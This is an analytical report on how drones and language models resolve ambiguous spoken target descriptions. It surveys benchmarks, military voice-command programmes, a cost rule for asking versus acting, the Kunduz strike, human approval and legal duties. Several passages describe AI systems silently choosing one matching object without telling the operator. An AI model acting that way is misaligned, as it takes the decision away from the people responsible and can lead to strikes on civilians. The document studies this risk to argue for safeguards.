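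The kind of description a model is trained on seems to matter as much as training on aerial pictures. Tian and colleagues trained a version of MM-GroundingDINO on each of three datasets and tested all three on UniRef-UAV. The version trained on SkyFind, whose million descriptions of aerial images mostly refer to one target each, correctly answered 2.2% of the queries that had a target. The version trained on gRefCOCO, whose pictures are taken from the ground but whose descriptions can refer to any number of targets, correctly answered 11.6%. Training on UniRef-UAV's own text gave 46.6%. SkyFind's descriptions are also longer, averaging 27 words compared with about five in the other two datasets, which may explain part of the poor result from training on it.

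Adding a reference picture to the text helps a model find the target, but the source of the picture matters. UAV-URNet returned exactly the right boxes for 65.3% of queries whose picture came from the same surroundings, usually a crop of the same object from a video frame two or three seconds away. The figure was 47.2% when the picture showed a similar object from the web. An operator who marks a van in an earlier frame therefore gives the drone better information than one who supplies a catalogue photograph.

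### How models did on RefDrone

RefDrone's results aren't split by number of targets either. Without extra training, the best of 13 models, CogVLM, got every box right for 18.2% of descriptions. Shikra, ONE-PEACE and SPHINX-v2 can return only one box, so they must fail on all 11,362 descriptions with more than one target. Even if they correctly return nothing when there is no target, that limit caps their score at roughly 37%, but they scored between 1.3% and 2.4%. Most of their failures on single targets must have another cause, such as the size of the objects.

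Sun and colleagues tried to improve counting. Their model, NGDINO, first predicts whether a description refers to zero, one, two, three, or four or more objects, then uses that prediction when it draws boxes. The prediction was right 53.5% of the time. In the larger version of the model, adding this step raised the share of descriptions with every box right from 22.3% to 23.9%.

A component that predicts the number of matching objects could help detect ambiguity. If the operator said "the white car" and the component predicted three, the drone could ask which one. But NGDINO learned from descriptions whose grammar usually agrees with the number of targets. It can learn that "car" means one and "cars" means several without counting, and this shortcut gives the wrong number when a singular description is ambiguous. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do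 better.

### Drones guided by dialogue

Fan and colleagues collected conversations about flying a simulated drone to a destination. The commander saw a satellite image with the destination marked and wrote instructions. The follower, a drone expert, flew the drone and could ask questions when the destination was hard to find. The 3,064 flights contain 6,269 rounds of dialogue. The first round of each flight is the opening instruction, which leaves 3,205 further rounds, or about one per flight.

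That figure isn't a rate of questions about ambiguous targets, because many of the questions may have concerned the route, and the simulator prompted others when the follower claimed to have arrived but was in the wrong place. Fan and colleagues don't report the number of these false claims, which would have helped show how often people flying drones pick the wrong object without asking. That number would also have included some cases where the follower found the right building but didn't line up the view accurately enough.

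The models trained on this collection predict where to fly from a recorded conversation, including a person's questions and the answers to them, and never ask questions of their own. The best model reached the destination in 6.3% of full flights over unfamiliar areas. On single rounds of dialogue, one model succeeded 13.3% of the time with images and 12.7% without them, so it was apparently following directions more than recognizing the destination.

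Later work has improved the models, but according to the survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), current methods still use dialogues collected in advance, and holding a live dialogue and using the answers in flight remain largely unsolved. In much other work on drone navigation, the drone gets one complete instruction at the start and no further help, so it can't ask questions. Like JAG-D, the tests with recorded dialogues measure only how well a model uses a conversation that has already taken place.

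### A real drone and several boxes

Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, tested a drone that asks clarifying questions. They told it to pick up medicine "from the box" and take it to an injured person, with several boxes of different sizes, shapes and colours in view. The drone's software estimates how likely each box is to be the one meant. If the uncertainty is high, it asks a yes/no question by voice, such as whether it should take the red box, and stops considering the boxes that the answer rules out.

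In 20 trials with different arrangements of boxes, the drone that could ask questions succeeded every time. A version that couldn't ask succeeded in 7 (35%). Fang and colleagues report that this version often failed to identify the right box. Since the drone that asked always completed the task, flying problems probably caused few of the 13 failures, and most were presumably wrong picks. The wrong-pick rate would then be near 65%, about what guessing among three boxes would produce, but the paper doesn't report wrong picks separately or state how many boxes were present.

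The result agrees with OntoPlan's indoor result, where answers from a person also prevented most failures. It doesn't show how often a drone that could ask would fail to ask, because the version that failed had no way to do so. Features such as colour also distinguished all the boxes, but they may not distinguish two white vehicles. These trials included no clear instructions, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

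Fang and colleagues examined unnecessary questions in a simulated warehouse fire, where the uncertainty was about smoke and a closed room rather than the choice of object. Their system asks about smoke only if the answer would change the route. It asked 1.4 questions per run, compared with 2.0 for a version that asked about everything, and both always succeeded. The same principle could reduce questions about vehicles. If the van and the pickup are side by side and the drone only has to photograph that part of the yard, it doesn't need to ask which one the operator meant.

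### Checks that don't cover the choice of object

Other drone systems check commands before carrying them out, but mostly for different faults. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), in *PEACE*, gave a simulated drone 108 instructions, including 12 to search for objects and 13 to fly to them. A language model writes a complete plan, and separate software carries it out. They describe three kinds of failure:

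- The language model writes a plan that breaks the required format or the mission rules.
- The drone can't detect the requested object or determine where it is.
- The plan would take the drone outside its permitted height or area, so the safety software rejects it.

The reported failures don't include any caused by several objects fitting one description. These are preliminary observations without failure rates, so the omission doesn't show that the problem never occurred. It would also have been easy to miss. The system calls the language model again only when an action fails, and the software would count flying to the wrong car as a success. The safety check would also pass it, provided the car was inside the permitted area. The planner receives a list of detected objects with their positions, so a rule that counted matches before take-off would be simple to add.

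In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns an operator's speech into four fields: an action, an addressee, optional details and a confidence score. The action must be one of 13, such as "inspect", "land" or "abort". The addressee must be one of nine: five numbered drones, three teams or all drones. Anything else becomes "unknown" and should lead to a question.

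This list prevents the language model from inventing an action or sending an order to a drone that doesn't exist, and it prevents the system from treating a place as an addressee. The system can still choose the wrong entry. Ameri and colleagues tested it on computer-generated speech in 11 accents. It got both the action and the addressee right for 70.5% of commands with clean sound and 62.9% with added noise. Speech recognition confused "two" with "too" and "red" with "read", and the language model had trouble telling "abort", which ends a mission, from "suspend", which pauses it. "Abort" and "suspend" are both valid entries, so a check against the list can't catch a mix-up between them.

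The list also doesn't restrict what the object can be. Ameri and colleagues use the word "target" for the drone that receives the order, and they put the place or thing to inspect in the optional details as free text. In the order "drone two, inspect the vehicle by the wall", the action and the addressee are both on the list, and a clear recording could get a high confidence score. The published procedure asks for clarification when several drones could be the addressee, but not when several vehicles fit the description. The order would therefore pass every check even with two vehicles by the wall, and the next software to receive it would have to detect the ambiguity or pick one.

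## What the rates suggest for designating targets by language

Armed forces have begun to develop drones, some of them armed, that take orders in ordinary language. Public accounts of these programmes usually explain who gives the order, and some describe how a person approves the mission plan, but they rarely make clear whether anyone confirms which object the software has chosen.

### Military systems that take orders in words

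The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest offers up to $100 million for software that lets one person direct many unmanned vehicles by voice or text. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, quotes a general who wants plain language to replace menus. He also wants the human to keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The announcement doesn't specify a step at which a person approves a target.

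Some of the contest's sample orders identify vehicles by number, which avoids the problem of reference. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives the example "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". But Strachan's *Team Players* cites another sample order, to "shadow that vessel" at a distance of 20 kilometres. If three vessels are in view, those words alone could refer to any of them.

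Later stages of the contest come closer to target designation, covering "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). Two people familiar with the contest said that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions and would have no targeting authority. Translation and targeting may be hard to keep separate. If the commander says "the vehicle by the wall", the translating model can pass the phrase on for other software to resolve, or it can choose the target itself by replacing the phrase with one vehicle's position.

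The contest was meant to last six months but was still running on 19 November, when Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the department planned to publish results at the end. Evaluators considered whether the software reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Neither criterion measures how often the software picks wrongly, and software that asks questions could score worse on the first.

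In a separate Pentagon test in January 2026, called Swarm Forge, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts could be true if the operator chose the tanks and the lead drone then located them. Neither source explained how the operator designated them or whether the operator used language to do so.

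The order of events is clearer in a strike demonstration by the US company Scout AI (2026). A commander gave the company's Fury software an objective, and Fury wrote a plan and submitted it for approval before starting. During the mission, a drone identified the target vehicle, and Fury redirected the other machines and arranged the next actions itself while a human supervised. NextGen Defense's description of the company's video also places the confirmation of orders before the search for the target. Neither account mentions anyone approving the particular vehicle the drone found. As described, the commander approved a plan before the drones found the target, and so before anyone could count the vehicles that fitted the description.

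Intelligence Community News describes a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission", which is apparently the same demonstration. Its description is compatible with the company's account if the approval covered only the plan.

Orders to Fury can contain ordinary referring expressions, as in an order to destroy "the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield". New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives another example, "find the red vehicle". If Fury can't see the vehicle, it can send other drones to look for it. A search that ends at the first red vehicle will miss any others, much as some models in QAsk-Nav accepted the first bed they saw.

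CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* (2026) describes a Russian system that also takes spoken or typed orders, in this case for groups of drones and ground robots. The system checks whether the machines can carry out the task, divides the work among them and waits for the operator to confirm the mission manually. The report doesn't explain whether the operator sees a particular target at that point or only the plan.

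Other developers do not let natural-language commands fire weapons. Anura, software from the US company Primordial Labs, lets soldiers direct drones in natural language (Military Times, 2025). The US Army ordered 8,000 licences for 2025, according to heise online's *Primeordial Labs controls military drones with natural language*, and the software runs without a large language model. Volný's *Řekneš a tank poslechne* reports that a planned version for the Abrams tank and the XM30 fighting vehicle could give tasks to drones but not fire weapons. The companies involved argue that functions such as communications and drone control are easier to verify and certify than firing.

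Excluding the weapon removes the most direct route from a silent pick to a strike, but an indirect one remains. If a soldier asks a drone to watch "the truck" and it follows the wrong one, its video and coordinates may still reach someone who can fire. In an earlier demonstration, Anura rejected an unintelligible command and sounded an alert. That safeguard wouldn't necessarily reject "the vehicle by the wall", which is intelligible but may fit two vehicles.

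### Whether results from kitchens apply to weapons

Some military systems use the same classes of model as the household experiments. Two contest entries include an open-source OpenAI model, and New Atlas describes Fury as a language model or VLA. In the planner tests, such models usually acted on one candidate without asking. Strachan has a similar worry about the contest, because robots need unambiguous orders and language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions.

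The objects may also be harder to tell apart, since models often fail to find vehicles in aerial images even when the description is clear. Speakers also cause errors. Volunteers told to be precise still gave ambiguous instructions, and an operator under fire may see less of the scene than the drone does and have less time to choose words.

However, people who direct air strikes train for the job and use standard wording, unlike volunteers in a household study. This difference matters less for the software sought in the orchestrator contest, which aims to let an ordinary servicemember command a group of vehicles without special training, Breaking Defense reports.

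Military operators can also add coordinates or a mark on a map. A position accurate to five metres distinguishes a van from a pickup 30 metres away from it, even if the words are vague. It may not distinguish two vehicles parked side by side. A phrase like "500 metres east of the airfield" is not a precise position, since an airfield can be several kilometres long.

Fixed procedures and purpose-built prompts could also help. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, such prompts made two planners abstain far more often. In the three-factor error formula, training and coordinates reduce the share of orders that are ambiguous, while prompts reduce the share of ambiguous orders for which the robot silently picks a target.

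The objects that match an instruction to a household robot, such as identical red bowls, are often interchangeable, but a military truck and a civilian one are never interchangeable as targets. Some military targets are interchangeable, as when a commander wants to stop any one of three tanks in a column. But if the software also counts a farmer's tractor as a match and chooses without asking, it could kill the farmer.

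The household percentages are therefore poor estimates for any weapon. But the tendency to settle on one match probably carries over to systems in which a general-purpose model uses camera images to interpret a phrase. It matters much less if the operator marks the object on a live picture and the software only tracks it.

Public test data can't show how often a system would pick the wrong vehicle when a speaker's description fits several. MSTAR, a collection of radar images from the 1990s, labels armoured vehicles by type. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (Aljohani, Mukkamalai and Olariu, 2024) mentions a detector trained on more than 10,000 labelled photographs of military equipment. *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* (IBTimes UK) describes a November 2026 investigation by the evaluation firm Vals that used simulated and real drone images, but the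 investigation's headline figures measure whether models marked any target, not whether they marked the right one. None of these sources records which vehicle a speaker meant, and no other public military dataset appears to.

### When asking is worth the cost

Whether a system should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that its pick is wrong, W the cost of acting on the wrong object and A the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected cost of q × W. If the answer always settles the matter, asking costs A, so the system should ask when

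q × W > A, which is the same as q > A / W

Suppose a household robot brings the wrong mug, and correcting the mistake is five times as much trouble for its owner as answering a question. The ratio W/A is 5, so the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 1/5, or 20%. For a weapon with a ratio of 10,000, the threshold is 1/10,000, or 0.01%. The table gives the expected loss from acting without asking, where one question counts as a loss of 1.

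| Chance of a wrong pick | Expected cost, ratio 5 | Better choice | Expected cost, ratio 10,000 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | Ask | 5,000 | Ask |
| 10% | 0.5 | Act | 1,000 | Ask |
| 1% | 0.05 | Act | 100 | Ask |
| 0.005% | 0.00025 | Act | 0.5 | Act |

A household robot and a weapon should both ask which object is meant when two are equally likely. When one is much more likely, a household robot with 90% confidence can reasonably bring the mug, but a weapon should still ask even at 99% confidence.

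The two ratios are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Asking can also do serious harm in combat. If troops are under fire and the delay does 2,000 times as much harm as an ordinary question, the ratio falls from 10,000 to 5. The rule would then allow an attack with a 20% chance of hitting the wrong object. Many people would reject that result, and a military could reasonably set an upper limit on q that applies however urgent the attack is.

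The rule also works only if the system can estimate q accurately. A model that misses the pickup will treat the van as the only candidate and estimate q as near zero. In the worked example with Robin3D, 9.9% of the instructions the model passed as clear were ambiguous. If it guesses wrong on half of those, about 5% of the passed instructions lead to the wrong object. That rate is below the household threshold of 20% but about 500 times the weapon's threshold.

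Even a much better detector would miss too many ambiguous orders. Suppose one order in ten is ambiguous between two equally likely vehicles and the detector never raises a false alarm. To keep wrong picks below 0.01% of the orders it passes, it would have to catch more than 99.8% of the ambiguous ones. ProGAL-VLA asked for clarification on 81% in its own benchmark. If a wrong strike is 10,000 times as bad as having to confirm an order, it is therefore better to confirm every designation, including those that seem clear. Confirming 1,000 orders would be a tenth as bad as one wrong strike.

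Conformal prediction, the calibration method behind KnowNo, has the same problem. Its formula needs at least 9,999 calibration examples for an error rate of one in 10,000. With fewer, the method has to keep every option on the shortlist, so the system asks for help whenever there is more than one option.

Answers can be wrong too. If q′ is the chance of a wrong pick that remains after asking, the rule becomes

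(q − q′) × W > A

If a question reduces the chance of a wrong pick from 50% to 5%, it is well worth asking at a ratio of 10,000, but the expected loss is still 500 units. A second check that independently missed one error in 20 would reduce the chance to 0.25%, and a third to 0.0125%, still slightly above the threshold. In practice the checks are rarely independent. An operator who has misremembered which vehicle is the target will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

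### When the radio link fails

A system that has lost its link can't ask, but it can hold fire. Holding has its own cost, H, because the target may escape or go on threatening someone. The system should hold when

q × W > H

For the household robot, W is 5. If waiting for the owner to return has a penalty of 2, the robot should wait when the chance of a wrong pick is above 40%. It should therefore wait if two mugs are equally likely to be the one meant, but bring the favourite if it is 90% sure that mug is the right one.

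For the weapon, W, the loss from hitting the wrong target, is 10,000. If the loss from holding fire is 100, the weapon should hold when the chance of a wrong pick is above 1%. If two vehicles are equally likely to be the intended target, that chance is 50%, so the weapon should hold unless the loss from holding exceeds 5,000.

Applying this rule automatically is dangerous because the weapon accepts more risk when it loses its link. With a working link, it asks a person whenever the chance of a wrong pick is above 0.01%. Without one, it fires if that chance is no more than 1%, a limit 100 times as high. An enemy could therefore raise the risk of a wrong pick by jamming the radio. A fixed rule against engaging any object that a person hadn't confirmed before the link failed would prevent this, but some valid targets would escape.

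This choice matters in the Pentagon's contest because its guidance requires the software to work with intermittent communications. Breaking Defense describes the aim as adapting a plan without stopping to ask for new instructions. The guidance also requires a realistic display of communications and autonomous behaviour, so that operators don't wrongly assume they are in control. Software could meet both requirements by continuing to navigate and observe while holding fire.

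Other safeguards for weapons out of contact don't address the choice between candidates. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and struck a target using a map that a person had drawn. A map can limit where a weapon strikes, but both the van and the pickup may be inside the permitted area. In the design by Aljohani and colleagues, a strike drone that can operate without continuous contact aborts its mission if civilians are close to the target. This protects bystanders if the drone has the right target, but if it has chosen a civilian's pickup by mistake, it may take the driver for the person it was sent to attack and not abort.

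### How pilots and controllers confirm a target

Militaries had to deal with misunderstood descriptions long before language models existed. In close air support, aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, and the pilot and the controller on the ground often see the target from very different angles. The US doctrine, Joint Publication 3-09.3, *Close Air Support*, has them exchange information in a set order. In outline:

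1. The controller briefs the pilot in a fixed format. The briefing includes the target's description, elevation and location, any mark on it, and the position of friendly troops.
2. The pilot reads back the critical items, including the elevation, location and any restrictions. The controller can then correct a number that the pilot misheard.
3. They confirm that they mean the same target, which the doctrine calls correlation. They may use coordinates, a laser or smoke mark, shared video or a spoken description of the surroundings.
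4. The controller clears the attack or calls it off.

When a controller and pilot rely on a spoken description, the controller usually starts with a large feature and works towards the target. In the yard, the controller might first direct the pilot to a long building with a red roof. Once the pilot sees it, the controller asks which vehicles are along the south wall. The pilot reports a white van and a white pickup, and the controller specifies the pickup. The pilot's report reveals the ambiguity even though the controller may never have noticed the van.

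A drone that picks a target silently skips the third step. Reading back the order doesn't replace that step, because a pilot who repeats "the vehicle by the wall" confirms only the words. Correlation works when the pilot adds something that wasn't in the order, such as the vehicle's colour or the presence of another vehicle. A drone could do the same by describing the object it has found, reporting any others that fit the order and waiting for a reply.

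Trained crews with coordinates can still attack the wrong target. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had the coordinates of a different building, but their targeting system directed them to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. The commander on the ground couldn't see either building.

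The Kunduz airstrike weakens the argument that coordinates make ambiguous descriptions harmless. Coordinates help only if someone stops when they don't match the description. Software could check for a mismatch every time if it keeps the original coordinates after choosing an object.

### What human approval can catch

Suppose the operator means the pickup, but the drone chooses the van. The screen shows a close-up of the van, the words "vehicle by the wall" and a button to approve the attack. The description fits the van, but the screen doesn't show that it also fits the pickup.

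An operator who gave the order and remembers the pickup may notice the mistake. This is much harder if both vehicles are white vans, because a close-up of one may look just like the other. If a different person approves the attack, they may know only the intended vehicle's description, and in that case they would have no reason to object, because the van fits it.

Human approval would have to be extremely reliable to meet the weapon's threshold. If two vehicles are equally likely to be the target, half of the picks the system makes without asking are wrong. To bring the final error rate on such orders down to 0.01%, the person approving them would have to catch 99.98% of the wrong picks. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, people missed about one in nine ambiguous questions about rooms, and a close-up gives the viewer less information than those participants had.

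Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions (automation bias). An operator who has approved 200 correct picks in a row may give the next one little attention.

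A better screen would show the surroundings, outline every object that fits and have the operator choose one. If the software missed the pickup, the operator might still spot it in the wide view. None of the studies described here compares this design with a close-up, so its benefit is unknown. It also can't help if the operator gives approval before the search, as apparently happened in Scout AI's demonstration. The system would need a second approval after finding the target.

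### Legal duties

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

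Under this duty, a commander can't skip a feasible check merely because the expected loss is small, although what is feasible depends on the circumstances. If the link works and there is time, it is hard to argue that asking "the van or the pickup?" is infeasible. The duty falls on people rather than software, and if the software picks one vehicle without mentioning the other, it can prevent them from fulfilling the duty because they don't know there was a second vehicle to rule out.

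US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) likewise describes the policy as subjecting such systems to human judgment, but not necessarily to direct human control. If a weapon can't complete an engagement in line with the commander's intentions, the directive requires it to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A weapon that has lost its link to the operator can't get that input, so it can only end the engagement.

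The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An operator who says "the vehicle by the wall" when only a van is there has arguably selected the van. If a pickup is there too, the description fits both vehicles and the software selects one. On that reading, the same weapon following the same order could be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how many vehicles are by the wall, and the operator wouldn't know which if the software chose without notifying them.
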